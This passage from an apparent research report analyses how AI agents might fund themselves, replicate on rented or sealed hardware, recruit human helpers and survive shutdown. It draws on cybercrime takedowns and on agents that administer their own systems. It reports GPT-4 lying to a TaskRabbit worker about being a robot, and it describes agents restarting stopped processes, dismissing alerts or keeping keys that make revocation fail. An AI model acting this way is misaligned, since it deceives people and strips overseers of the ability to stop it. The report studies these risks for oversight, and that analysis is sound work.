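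The machines in these markets communicate over the public internet, and the slow connections make it hard to train a large model on them. Running a trained model is much easier. Allen and colleagues note that sixteen H100s can serve DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters, and they expect these networks to suit jobs that don't need an immediate answer. An agent working alone can usually wait a few extra seconds for each step. A smaller model that fits on one processor avoids the slow connections between machines.

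Reliability is harder to judge. An owner might exaggerate a machine's speed or take it offline during a job, and Allen and colleagues treat detecting dishonest owners as an open research problem. An agent would have to keep its records elsewhere, as it would with cheap cloud machines that the provider can reclaim.

### Hosting in sealed hardware

An agent that rents a stranger's machine would normally expose its secret key to the machine's owner. A trusted execution environment, a sealed region inside a processor, is meant to prevent this. According to *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), the processor checks the program before starting it and prevents the machine's operating system from accessing the program's memory. It also encrypts any data the program saves. Researchers have extended the technique to the processors that run language models.

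The processor can also produce a signed statement identifying the program inside, which outsiders can compare with the code they expect. *Secure Autonomous Agent Payments* (2025) proposes that a smart contract release money only after checking such a statement. This is meant to protect users by preventing a host from stealing the agent's key or altering its instructions.

The same protection could let an operator give up control in a way that others can verify. If the program creates its key inside the sealed region and contains no command to reveal it, the operator never gets a copy. Anyone who inspects the code and the processor's statement can confirm this. An operator might give up control to convince customers that nobody can steal from the wallet, but could then no longer cut off the agent's money.

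The owner of a machine can shut down a sealed program running on it, even without being able to read what is inside. Allen and colleagues say that blockchains have very high availability because many computers run them, but are poorly suited to the storage and computing demands of AI. A blockchain can therefore keep an agent's money and contracts available while the language model still depends on ordinary machines.

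Developers have begun to combine the two approaches. Marino and Juels describe a partnership between ElizaOS, which makes agent software, and Oasis, a blockchain network built from sealed machines. If one owner on such a network switched off the machine running an agent, the agent could resume on another, provided its key and records had already reached a second sealed region. Several owners would then have to act to stop it, and none of them could see which agent they were hosting.

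Allen and colleagues suggest a way to check an agent's code without exposing it. A language model inside the sealed region would inspect the code and publish a verdict tied to that exact version. A host could refuse any program without a favourable verdict. They say it is an open question whether someone could write harmful code that passes the inspection.

### Do these services already allow an agent to copy itself?

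Haseeb Qureshi, a cryptocurrency investor, expects independent agents to appear and considers access to services a minor obstacle. In a March 2026 interview, Bankless' *Haseeb Quereshi* (2026), he says such an agent could sign up for an internet service that doesn't check identity, and the FBI would then not know which server it was on. But he compares these agents to plankton living on spare resources, and doubts they could easily support themselves through honest work.

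Qureshi shares the objection that competition would leave an agent little profit from ordinary jobs, since customers can buy a model's output directly from its developer. Trading wouldn't help either, because if an unmodified model could make money on a market, a trading firm such as Jane Street would run thousands of copies with faster connections and take the profits first. The remaining option is to start a business, which requires an idea that thousands of copies of the same model wouldn't also have. Qureshi thinks a person would have to supply that idea.

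He concludes that agents' main advantage over people would be in crime, because nobody can jail software. But the authorities can order a host to shut down an agent's server, so the advantage lasts only while they can't find the server.

Existing services support the claim that an agent could buy what it needs. *Self-Sovereign Agent* identifies companies that sell access to language models for cryptocurrency, and the compute markets rent out processors. Price isn't a clear barrier, though the advertised discounts are unverified. Identity checks are a bigger barrier, because paying in cryptocurrency avoids the bank's check but not any check the host makes itself. Allen and colleagues cite tests in which models could start rented servers and write programs that copied themselves, but had trouble with identity verification. The services may be enough for someone who can use all of them reliably,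 but no model in those tests completed the whole process.

Having enough money to start copies also doesn't guarantee that they will survive. *What happens when AI agents become self-sustaining and begin to replicate?* argues, much as Segerie did, that agents able to cover their costs will survive and spread. *Self-Sovereign Agent* adds a condition that new copies must appear faster than people remove them. Suppose that, on average, each copy starts another every 30 days and hosts remove each one after 20 days. Each copy would then start an average of two-thirds of another before being removed (20 ÷ 30), and the agent would eventually die out. If hosts took 60 days, each copy would start two others and the number would grow. The hosts' response time can therefore matter as much as the agents' income.

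### Has any agent paid its own way?

*Self-Sovereign Agent* counts an agent as self-funding when its expected revenue is at least equal to its operating costs over the same period:

revenue ≥ model use + tools and outside services + servers and storage + transaction fees + failed attempts

The paper's closest example is an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and reportedly earned about $200 in a week, but the paper doesn't give the agent's costs. It also mentions a model that reportedly costs about $1 an hour to run in some configurations. Running that model all week would cost about $168, leaving about $32 for all other costs. The blogging agent might have run for only a few hours and made a larger profit, or it might have used a more expensive model and lost money.

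Broader evidence was also weak when the paper appeared in April 2026. The paper cites the Remote Labor Index, a test based on real freelance projects, in which the agent Manus completed 2.5% of the work to a professional standard. Newer models may do better, but the test measures completed work, not profit. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), a survey of agents on blockchains, places agents that fund themselves from blockchain revenue in one of its emptiest categories. Many trading agents are in use, but the survey found almost no formal analysis of their security or incentives.

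No known audited record shows an agent earning more than its computing costs over a sustained period. Such a record would have to include the model bills, exclude gifts and the operator's starting money, and value tokens at the price someone actually paid. An agent could still cover its costs with gifts, as Lobstar Wilde's tokens suggest, so the lack of documented profits does not prove that an agent needs its original sponsor.

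*Much Ado About Autonomy* goes further, arguing that attempts to build fully independent agents all fail because only a person can decide what an agent should pursue. This is a good reason to doubt that agents will invent their own businesses, but a weaker reason to think that people will keep control of them. A person could tell an agent once to earn enough to keep running, and then lose the ability to stop it.

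Hyperdimensional's *On the Loose* reports that the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did not copy their weights, but it predicts that agents that pay for their own hosting will appear sooner or later.

### Who can still intervene

Even an agent with its own key has to deal with people who can refuse it:

| Who can act | What they can do | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanges and companies that hold customers' keys | Check identity, refuse to convert money or freeze an account | An agent that earns and spends only cryptocurrency may not need them |
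| Stablecoin issuers | Freeze the balance at an address | They have to know the address, and can freeze only their own coin |
| Operators of compute markets | Remove a customer or a listing | Some networks may have nobody with this power |
| Owners of the hardware | Turn off the machine | Each can act only on their own machines |

US regulation concentrates on exchanges. Allen and colleagues explain that in 2013 the Treasury's financial-crimes bureau, FinCEN, classed exchanges and currency administrators, but not ordinary users, as money transmitters. An agent that pays another agent directly from its own wallet deals with neither an exchange nor an administrator. The authorities have also prosecuted people linked to Tornado Cash, a mixer that makes payments harder to trace, arguing that maintaining it amounted to running a regulated business. Allen and colleagues ask whom the authorities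 would prosecute if an agent ran such a service.

Wu (2026), in *Where AI meets blockchain*, observes that the people who wrote cryptocurrency rules did not anticipate software making transactions with no person involved. Marino and Juels add that users can already choose exchanges and stablecoins with lax checks. If one exchange refuses an agent, the agent may therefore move to a less careful competitor, as it may when a model provider closes its account.

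A stablecoin issuer can freeze its coins wherever they are sent. This is particularly relevant to agents, since they usually pay in stablecoins through the x402 payment protocol. An agent could hold other cryptocurrencies instead, but its budget would then rise and fall with their prices.

There is little evidence of how often anyone uses these powers. After the US government imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash addresses, Circle, which issues the stablecoin USDC, froze 75,000 coins (about $75,000) belonging to Tornado Cash users, according to *Crypto Mixers and Privacy Coins*. The lending service Aave also blocked users who had received Tornado Cash funds, including some to whom pranksters had sent small, unrequested amounts. The freeze shows that an issuer will act when a government names the addresses, but not how quickly it would respond to a report about an unidentified agent or how much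 the agent would have spent by then.

There is even less evidence about compute markets. No figures have turned up for how often their operators remove customers, or how often hardware owners end a rental because of what a program is doing. Allen and colleagues say that a fully decentralised network has no operator who can suspend a misbehaving agent, but they note that many cryptocurrency projects are decentralised in name only. If a company still runs the marketplace, the authorities can order it to suspend the agent. Otherwise, they would have to find the owner of each machine the agent was using and reach enough of them before it moved.

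## People who work for AI agents or help them willingly

An agent with its own wallet still has no legal identity, bank account or way to act in the physical world, but a person can supply all three. Someone who can pass an identity check can open an account at a host that would refuse the agent, and someone with a bank account can turn the agent's cryptocurrency into ordinary money. A person can also collect a parcel, or buy a gaming computer and leave it running at home. According to *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a legal paper, an agent that hires people gains all their physical abilities, such as driving a car or moving objects.

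Some paid helpers know they are working for an AI agent. Others think their employer is a person, or know it is an agent but not what the job is for. Volunteers may help because they are attached to a model or share its apparent aims. If paid workers learn that an agent has deceived them, they may stop or go to the police. Volunteers are less likely to do either, because they already know whom they are helping.

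ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example* describes a 2023 test in which OpenAI's GPT-4 hired a worker on the errand marketplace TaskRabbit to solve visual puzzles meant to keep software out. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment. The model came up with that excuse itself, but the researchers had set the task, supplied the accounts and a debit card, carried out its browser commands by hand and written the reasoning step that sent it back to the worker for help. Although the test is good evidence that a model could mislead a paid helper, it provides little evidence that GPT-4 could have arranged the job alone.

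### Marketplaces where agents can hire people

RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, lets AI agents hire people directly. An agent connects through an API, posts a task and chooses among the people who apply. The site holds the payment until the requester approves proof of the work. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* describes early listings that offered $100 for holding a sign saying an AI had paid for it, and others for collecting a parcel from a post office.

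Far more people than agents signed up. Soon after its launch, RentAHuman claimed more than 81,000 workers and about 80 active agents, according to The News International's *Rent-a-Human lets AI agents hire people for real world tasks*. By July, it claimed more than 776,000 sign-ups, according to JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026). In December, its homepage advertised more than 787,000 profiles but gave no figure for completed tasks.

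Many of those profiles may not represent real workers. Artificial Studio's *The AI story that was too good to be true* (2026) summarises an investigation by the German newspaper Die Zeit, based on data a researcher downloaded from the site in February. More than 400,000 of 500,000 profiles were duplicates, and every profile showed zero bookings. Three people who had said that a bot called Memeothy hired them told the newspaper that they had contacted the bot themselves and that the deals took place on X. This is a second-hand account from a company that sells AI tools, and the data covers only the site's first weeks. The company behind the site says in its profile on the website of Y Combinator, a start-up investor, that more recent work includes data collection for robotics firms and an AI-managed laundromat.

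A WIRED reporter offered his services to AI agents for $5 an hour and earned nothing in two days, according to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*. No agent approached him, so he began applying for jobs. An agent called Adi offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material to Anthropic on behalf of an AI start-up. When he hesitated, it sent him ten messages in 24 hours. The agent was promoting the start-up, presumably with the start-up's money.

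Two academic studies of the listings tried to establish who was posting them. In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) collected all 303 listings visible on 20 February. Of these, 99 had come through channels meant for software, and one account had posted twenty listings with a median gap of 28 seconds. That speed suggests automation, but a person could still have told the software what to post. The site labelled 300 of the 303 requesters as human, including all 99 that used the software channels, so workers had no reliable way to tell who was employing them.

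Few of these listings led to a hire. They offered 12,049 places in total, and requesters had filled fewer than 3% of them. Of the 37 listings marked as completed, 35 had no worker recorded. One of the researchers applied for a job following an Instagram page, did the task and sent a screenshot as proof, but never heard back and was not paid.

Some of the listings would be useful to an agent trying to replace its suppliers. Mehta and Deshkumar identified eight that asked workers to create accounts in bulk or open verified financial accounts, usually for $12 to $15 each. Others asked people to impersonate someone at work or to check facts on the ground. The median payment across all listings was $25 per worker, which is small compared with the $1,700 a month it cost to rent one H100 in March. Seven simple text rules flagged 52 suspicious listings with one false alarm. However, the researchers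 wrote the rules after reading the listings, and requesters could reword their posts to avoid being flagged.

YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, examined 981 listings that were public on 31 May, all but one of them on RentAHuman. Removing advertisements and similar posts left 779 requests for work. The sites labelled the requester as human in 676 of these and as an agent or bot in 72, but nobody had verified the labels, and the 72 listings appeared under only 20 names. Three-quarters of the agent-labelled listings required physical action, compared with 45% of the human-labelled ones. He calls a related pattern a hypothesis, because he chose the comparison after seeing the results and many of the agent-labelled listings were for research fieldwork.

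In August, YeckehZaare found no open jobs on one rival site and four on another. These marketplaces show that people will offer to work for software, but there is no reliable count of the jobs that agents have commissioned and people have completed. There is also no documented case of an agent using such a marketplace to keep running after its operator had cut it off.

### Volunteers and attachment to particular models

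Volunteers would be more useful to an agent than people who do single errands, because they might keep helping for months. The best evidence that people form strong attachments to a model comes from the protests over GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that many people used as a companion.

OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT in August 2025. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) collected reactions in Japanese and English. One Japanese user wrote, "That bond is gone. I cried all morning." Users campaigned under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI temporarily restored GPT-4o for paying customers, according to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026). In early 2026, OpenAI announced that it would end API access to GPT-4o in February.

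Users objected to the model's removal for both personal and practical reasons. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts and found signs of a personal bond, such as describing the model as a companion, in 402 of them (27%). Other users had spent a long time building work routines around the model and complained that its sudden removal hurt their business. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted about 57,400 posts by theme and classed 6,262 of them (11%) as about collective action.

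There is much less evidence that users acted because a model urged them to. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* cites a researcher's warning that a model trained to respond to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. But a model can have that effect without urging anyone to act. A user who finds GPT-5 cold has enough reason to campaign for the old model, and so does a business owner whose routines have stopped working.

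GPT-4o was a closed model, so its users could only pressure OpenAI to keep it available. Their pressure delayed its retirement, which shows how customers can make an operator less willing to withdraw support. Users attached to a small open-weight model could run it themselves on a gaming graphics card, for about $136 a month by the earlier figures. One volunteer could therefore provide the hardware, electricity, internet connection and accounts that an agent would otherwise have to get from several suppliers.

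### Could an agent talk people into helping?

An agent without existing admirers would have to recruit strangers. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares how well AI systems and skilled humans persuade people. The researchers first released the study in June 2026 and later added a follow-up survey. Its four experiments included 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants whom the AI or human persuaders tried to influence.

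In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation. They were not told whether they were talking to an AI or a human. The AI systems shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than elite debaters, including four world champions, and by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers. The debaters were still less persuasive after being coached with the AI that had beaten them.

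The AI systems' speed seems to explain much of their advantage. They wrote an average of 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI systems to human speed and length, the systems did no better than the coached debaters. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

In the fourth experiment, participants received a real £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Of the 2,888 participants, 1,528 talked to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, 1,019 to one of 18 canvassers from a fundraising firm that had worked for the charity, and 341 to an AI about an unrelated subject. Compared with the last group, those who talked to Claude gave about 21 pence more and those who talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more.

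But the effects faded. In September 2026, about four and a half months after the conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants in the donation experiment another £1 and found that the conversations had no detectable effect on how much they donated. The AI systems' average effect on political opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. An agent that relied on persuasion would probably have to keep talking to its helpers.

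Giving part of a £1 bonus to a well-known charity is also a much smaller favour than hosting an unknown program or opening a bank account for it. The participants were paid volunteers in an online study, whereas most people would not spend ten minutes reading messages from a stranger. An agent would need accounts on messaging services to reach people.

But an agent can approach many people and needs only a few to agree. Suppose it held 100,000 conversations and wrote five replies of 294 words in each. It would write about 200 million tokens, which would cost roughly $3,000 at the price implied by Bollinger and colleagues' estimate of $75 for five million tokens. If one person in 10,000 agreed to host it and one in 1,000 reported it, the agent would gain ten hosts and the authorities would receive about a hundred reports. Nobody has measured either rate, and the agent's chances depend heavily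 on which is higher.

### Do helpers bring back human control?

People who think dependence limits agents can object that an agent with helpers still depends on humans. Helpers can refuse a task, report the agent or stop when their pay runs out. They can also steal from it, for example by keeping a payment without doing the work. According to JURIST, no legal system recognises an agent as a person, so an agent could not sue a dishonest helper in its own name.

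An agent can reduce the risk of theft by withholding payment until it has proof, but the proof creates records that could identify the worker. About 31% of the requests that YeckehZaare studied asked for evidence of the worker's identity, and 37% asked for photographs. Investigators who obtained those records could find the workers and question them. They could also trace and arrest a worker whose real name was on a hosting account or a lease, as often happens to people who hold bank accounts for criminals.

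More helpers would make an agent less dependent on each one but easier to discover. If each helper had a 2% chance of reporting the agent in any month, an agent with one helper would have a 78% chance of getting through a year without a report (0.98¹²), while an agent with ten would have a 9% chance (0.98¹²⁰). A single report might not stop the agent, though, if the helper who made it knew nothing about the other nine or where the agent was running.

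People who help an AI agent often know very little about the purpose of their work. In one group of listings that Mehta and Deshkumar found, an automated system asked workers to phone a public library and send the answers to a web address, where software collected them. A worker could do this without knowing what the answers were for, just as someone could receive a processor in a parcel and plug it in without knowing what it would be used for. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* warns that hiring people through an agent also spreads responsibility from the user to the agent to the worker, which makes it harder to decide who should be held accountable for the result.

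An agent's dependence on helpers also does not give control back to its operator. Suppose a company closes its agent's accounts, but a stranger in another country is already running a copy on a home computer. The company cannot switch off that copy and may not know the stranger exists. The agent still depends on a person who can switch it off, but that person has no duty to follow the company's instructions. To stop the agent, someone would have to find the stranger and either persuade them to turn it off or get a court or the police to intervene.

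A worker who didn't know they were hosting an AI agent might unplug it as soon as the police explained, but a committed volunteer might refuse, or pass the weights to someone else first. The volunteer would in effect be the agent's new operator, and the authorities would have to treat them as an opponent. They could still go to the volunteer's home and seize the computer.

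## What cybercrime shows about controls on hosting and payment

Cybercriminals have much the same problem as an agent whose operator has cut it off. They need servers, accounts and ways to receive and spend money, and most suppliers would refuse them if they knew who they were dealing with. Yet cybercrime persists, which might suggest that controls on hosting and payment have too many gaps to stop an agent.

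How far that inference holds depends on why crime persists. The same criminals may survive every attempt to cut them off, or new ones may replace those who give up. Only the first case would suggest that a particular agent could keep running while the authorities tried to stop it. Annual crime totals don't show which is happening. They also leave out everyone a bank or host turned away, so they can't be used to measure how often the controls work.

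### Losses, ransoms and illicit cryptocurrency

Victims reported $20.9 billion in losses to the FBI in 2025, five times the $4.2 billion reported in 2020, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). Online fraud made up about 85% of the 2025 total. CyberScoop notes that the figures cover only crimes reported to the FBI.

Reported losses can leave out much of the money lost to ransomware, which blocks access to a victim's computers until the victim pays. The FBI recorded $32 million in ransomware losses in 2025, and warns that this figure is artificially low because some victims report no amount. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, found about $820 million in ransomware payments that year, according to The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*.

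| Measure | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Losses that victims reported to the FBI | $16.6 billion | $20.9 billion |
| Ransomware payments, Chainalysis' first count | $813 million | $820 million |
| Ransomware payments, later count | $892 million | Chainalysis expects $900 million |
| Cryptocurrency received by sanctioned entities | about $13 billion | $104 billion |
| Other illicit cryptocurrency | about $46 billion | about $50 billion |

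Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%* compares the later count for 2024 with the first count for 2025. Comparing the first counts for both years gives a 1% rise in payments. Since gangs claimed 50% more attacks, they earned about a third less per claimed attack. However, their claims are not wholly reliable. In July 2026, the gang DeadLock listed a batch of victims that were apparently older cases, according to Help Net Security's *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (2026).

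Chainalysis estimates that 28% of victims paid in 2025, a record low. DLA Piper's *Key takeaways from the S-RM Cyber Incident Insights Report 2026* (2026) reports that the security firm S-RM found the opposite trend among its own cases, where the share rose from 14% to 24%. If Chainalysis is right, victims' refusal to pay explains much of the lower income per attack. Chainalysis points to better incident response and to regulators who discourage payment as reasons fewer victims paid, according to The Record. It also says that sanctions and takedowns aimed at hosting raised criminals' costs, according to Crowdfund Insider's *On-Chain Ransomware Payments Dip Slightly but Remain Relatively Stable*. That claim is harder to check because criminals don't publish what they spend on hosting.

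Illicit cryptocurrency flows surged in 2025 mostly because of sanctions evasion, often by states, so the surge is weak evidence about what an agent without a state behind it could do. Addresses that Chainalysis linked to illicit activity received at least $154 billion that year, 162% more than in 2024 but less than 1% of all cryptocurrency transactions, according to Help Net Security's *Crypto crime hits record levels as state actors move billions* (2026). Transparency International U.S. (2026) reports a similar estimate of $158 billion from a rival firm, TRM Labs. Asia Times reports that $104 billion of the total went to sanctioned entities, an increase of 694%. The 2024 figures in the table are calculated from these growth rates, and they imply that all other illicit flows grew by only about 9%.

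Stablecoins carried 84% of the illicit volume, although their issuers can freeze them. Chainalysis' *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* notes that issuers often do so when they learn that criminals hold the coins. But this control works only if the issuer is willing to use it, and some issuers have no interest in doing so. A7A5, a rouble-backed stablecoin that Help Net Security associates with sanctions evasion, processed more than $93 billion in its first year.

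### Hosts and helpers that criminals rely on

A bulletproof host is a hosting company that knowingly serves criminals and helps them stay online when the authorities try to shut them down (Paganini, 2025, *U.S. Sanctions Russia's Aeza Group for aiding crooks with bulletproof hosting*). These companies advertise themselves as "bulletproof" because they ignore legal filings and complaints from victims (The Record). One of them, Zservers, leased internet addresses to partners of the ransomware gang LockBit (Willkie, 2025, *United States, United Kingdom and Australia impose joint sanctions*).

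An agent that found such a host would not have to hide that it was an AI. But these hosts also rely on suppliers. The Hacker News (2025) describes a wallet that the Russian host Aeza used to collect customers' payments and forward the money to exchanges. Authorities that can't reach the host may still reach an exchange that handles its money.

Criminals also need people who can receive money. These people, called money mules, let criminals move funds through their bank accounts, sometimes without knowing it. In March 2025 a Missouri home buyer followed instructions in a fraudulent email and wired more than $1.3 million to the wrong account. The FBI found that the account's owner was also a victim. Someone running a different scam had told them to send $1 million on to Hong Kong. The FBI asked the bank to freeze the account. A month later a city government in Oregon sent more than $6 million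 to the same account, and the bank questioned the transfer because of the earlier freeze. The city's bank recalled the money.

An agent could use mules in the same way, but each one is a single point of failure, and a bank that has caught a mule once will recognise the account. Freezing stolen money also depends on speed. When the FBI's recovery team asked banks to freeze money in 3,900 cases in 2025, the banks stopped 58% of the $1.16 billion at stake. The amount stopped was only about 3% of all losses reported to the FBI, partly because few cases reach the team.

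North Korea's remote workers resemble an AI agent with human helpers more closely than most criminals do. According to the FBI, the North Korean government has sent thousands of people abroad to trick companies into hiring them for remote IT jobs, and uses their earnings to fund its weapons programme. Some of these workers depend on accomplices in the country where they claim to live. In July 2025, a US court sentenced Christina Chapman, an Arizona woman, to eight and a half years in prison for helping such workers hold jobs at more than 300 US companies. The Justice Department said the scheme brought in more than $17 million.

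The success of these workers suggests that people whom employers never meet in person can pass hiring checks at hundreds of companies and earn far more than it costs to rent a few processors. An AI agent might do the same, since it would also deliver its work over the internet. But a government organised these workers, and they could appear on camera as themselves, yet they still needed Chapman. Finding her gave investigators a link to hundreds of employers at once.

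Stolen computing power is harder to count than stolen money. Symantec researchers described attackers running AI models at their victims' expense, but the FBI's list of crime types has no category for stolen cloud or AI accounts. Prices on criminal markets give an indirect indication. The average price of access to a hacked organisation fell from about $1,400 in 2023 to $439 in 2026, according to Darkweb IQ figures cited by The Record. Darkweb IQ attributes the fall to an oversupply of cheap access with limited practical use.

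At the March 2026 price, $439 would rent a machine with eight H100s for about a day. Few hacked organisations are likely to own such a machine, and one that does would probably notice someone else using it. A stolen AI account would remove the need for one, but only until the provider closed the account.

### How long takedowns last

Some of the best before-and-after measurements concern websites that sell denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic until it stops responding. In December 2022 the FBI seized web addresses belonging to the 48 largest of these services, and in May 2023 authorities seized 13 more addresses. In *Assessing the Aftermath*, Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) measured visits to the sites and compared several records of attacks worldwide. Some of the researchers worked with the police on the operation.

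More than half of the first group of sites came back, typically within one day, as did all of the second group, typically within two days. But the returning sites attracted 80% to 90% fewer visitors than before. Worldwide attack volume fell by 20% to 40% after the first seizures and hardly at all after the second. The effect did not last much longer than six weeks in any dataset.

The two rounds of seizures were 20 weeks apart, so even if both had worked equally well, attacks would have been back to normal for most of the time between them. The previous large operation was four years earlier, in December 2018. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019) found that one of the services seized then had a new site among the world's million most popular within three days. Customers could still log in with their old passwords.

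A seizure of this kind removes the address where customers find a service, but not necessarily the software or customer records behind it. The lasting damage is the loss of customers, which would hurt an agent that relied on sales to pay its rent. If the agent had been just breaking even and lost 80% of its customers, it would have to find 80% of its rent elsewhere. The loss would not affect an agent if a supporter paid its rent.

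Vu and colleagues also describe earlier attempts to restrict payments and discourage customers:

- In 2017 PayPal closed accounts belonging to the attack services. Their revenue dropped significantly, and they switched to cryptocurrency.
- From December 2017 to June 2018 Britain's National Crime Agency spent a few thousand pounds on search advertisements warning that the attacks were illegal. Demand for attacks on British targets stopped growing for six months while attacks on other countries kept rising, but the effect vanished shortly after the advertisements ended.

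PayPal's action is the closest parallel to a bank refusing an agent. It hurt the sellers' income, but they found another way to be paid, and PayPal could not use the same control against them again.

Sanctions on hosts are slower to take effect because they cannot switch off a server in another country. When the US Treasury sanctioned Aeza on 1 July 2025, it froze the company's American assets and barred Americans from dealing with it. The security company Silent Push then detected Aeza moving its infrastructure. Aeza also set up a British-registered company, Hypercore, according to Cyberwarzone's *Sanctions Hit Russia’s Bulletproof Hosting Provider*. The Treasury sanctioned Hypercore that November, when it joined Britain and Australia in sanctioning another Russian host, Media Land. It had taken the authorities more than four months to respond to the change of name. No one has published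 figures on how many customers Aeza lost during that time.

Operators of cryptocurrency services have also started new ones after a shutdown. The US Treasury sanctioned the Russian exchange Garantex in April 2022, but it continued to operate for almost three years. It closed in March 2025, after American and European authorities seized its web addresses and Tether, the largest stablecoin issuer, froze about $28 million. Its operators stayed in business through a successor, Grinex, which the Treasury sanctioned that August.

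Huione, a Cambodian group, ran a marketplace on the messaging app Telegram where money launderers found customers. In May 2025 Telegram closed Huione's channels, and the US Treasury proposed cutting the group off from American banks. Many of the sellers moved to rival marketplaces. Chinese-language laundering networks, which had been prominent on Huione's marketplace, handled $16.1 billion in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026). That total includes the months before the closure, so we can't tell from it how much business the networks lost because of the closure.

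Botnets have also come back after police takedowns. Police in several countries took over the servers controlling Emotet, a large botnet, in January 2021, and it was active again that November. That ten-month gap was much longer than the pause in denial-of-service attacks, perhaps because a botnet's operators have to infect thousands of computers again, while a website needs only a new address.

LockBit suffered more lasting damage. An international police operation disrupted the gang in 2024. It relaunched, but many of the partners who carried out its attacks seem not to have returned. The FBI still ranked it seventh among the ransomware variants that victims reported in 2025. But Help Net Security reports that LockBit listed fewer victims in each successive quarter of 2026 and fell out of the ten most active gangs.

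Ransomware grew overall while LockBit shrank. Gangs listed 2,830 victims in the third quarter of 2026, the most on record, and 42 of the 117 active gangs were making their first known claims. The ten largest gangs accounted for 49% of victims, down from 71% in the first quarter. Other gangs seem to have largely replaced LockBit. The police did it lasting harm, but its partners could work for other gangs.

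New gangs can start small by buying what they lack. The Gentlemen, one of the two most active gangs of 2026, had a core of about nine people, according to @IT's *2026年上半期ランサムウェア動向まとめ アサヒを襲ったQilinが首位* (2026). Outside partners did much of the remaining work, and the gang's administrator used AI coding tools to build its control panel in about three days. An agent could likewise buy specialised services from criminals instead of mastering every step itself.

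### Where criminals and agents differ

Most cybercriminals need little computing power. A website that sells attacks can run on an ordinary server, which many hosts can supply. But an agent running a large model needs scarce processors for as long as it operates. A bulletproof host that wanted to serve it would have to obtain those processors, and a Russian host would face US export controls. This difference between cybercriminals and agents shrinks if the agent can manage with a model that fits on a gaming card, or if it uses someone else's AI account.

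Money is less of an obstacle for an agent willing to commit crimes. The median ransom was $400,000 in the third quarter of 2026, according to figures from the incident-response firm Coveware reported by Help Net Security. That would rent eight H100s for about 29 months at the March price, so such an agent would have trouble finding a host before it ran short of money to pay for one.

A criminal can also survive the loss of every server, whereas an agent cannot act without one. Police arrested seven people when they seized the addresses of the 48 largest attack services, so most of the operators were probably free to start again. Stopping every running copy of an agent at once could end it, because its stored weights and records would do nothing until a person or another program started them. But if even one copy kept running elsewhere, it could look for new servers, as those operators did.

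Governments protect some criminals, though not unconditionally. The Record reported that Russia had arrested two of Aeza's leaders over BlackSprut, a darknet drug market, and that a third man kept the company running. An agent has no citizenship to give it even this limited protection. It could still benefit from a host in a country that refuses to cooperate with foreign police, or from a government that found it useful, though it would then depend on that government.

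Agents have some advantages over human criminals. Police can arrest a criminal, and that arrest can lead them to others. In September 2026 the authorities in Jordan reportedly detained an alleged member of the ShinyHunters gang, who was said to be cooperating with the United States. The threat of prison does not work on an agent, so police can use it only against the agent's human helpers. But records on the machine running one copy of an agent might lead investigators to the other copies.

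Many criminals have also had years of practice at avoiding the police. The *June 2026 progress report* (2026) from METR, an organisation that tests AI models' abilities, found that agents performed significantly worse on challenges requiring strategic judgment, stealth and the ability to model adversaries. An agent would need these skills to keep finding new hosts while someone was hunting it. This suggests that agents in mid-2026 would have been less able to survive than criminals are, but it may not apply to later models.

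### Higher costs and smaller scale

The evidence from cybercrime supports the moderate version of the argument from dependence, that controls on suppliers raise costs and limit scale. The attack services lost most of their visitors, PayPal's refusal to handle their payments cut their revenue, and LockBit never regained its position. But the evidence also suggests that such controls can't reliably stop a whole kind of activity, since attack services returned within days and new ransomware gangs replaced LockBit.

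The chances of stopping a particular agent are probably better than crime totals suggest. Those totals include newcomers who replace criminals who have been stopped, but a new agent would not restore the old one's money, accounts or plans. If many people were releasing agents, however, replacement would matter as much as it does in ransomware, and the authorities could stop one agent after another without reducing the number at large.

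The limit on scale is probably stricter for agents that need data-centre processors than for criminals, because a gang can double its attacks by recruiting partners who bring their own computers.

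## Agents that administer the systems they run on

Criminals and escaped agents have to find suppliers willing to serve them, but an agent that runs its operator's computer systems already has processors, accounts and a legitimate reason to use them. The operator can decide to revoke this access, but may have to rely on the agent to carry out the decision.

To cut off an agent that works on a company's rented machines, staff have to find every process the agent has started, revoke the agent's keys, stop the processes and check that none has restarted. This is routine when the agent is an ordinary user, but harder when it also starts the company's jobs, issues the company's keys, keeps the list of what is running and sorts the security alerts.

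| What staff need to do | How it can fail if the agent does that job | What could still reveal or prevent the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the problem | The agent dismisses the alert as a false alarm | Alerts that also go to a person |
| Find every copy | The list of running jobs is incomplete | The cloud company's bill |
| Revoke its keys | The agent holds or issues another key | A rule that a person must approve new keys |
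| Stop the processes | The agent restarts them, as it would after a crash | Closing the whole cloud account |
| Confirm that it has stopped | The record wrongly shows that it has | Power and network readings taken outside the system |

These failures can happen even if the agent has no desire to survive. An agent whose job is to keep a service running might restart a process that someone had stopped on purpose, because it couldn't tell a deliberate stop from a crash.

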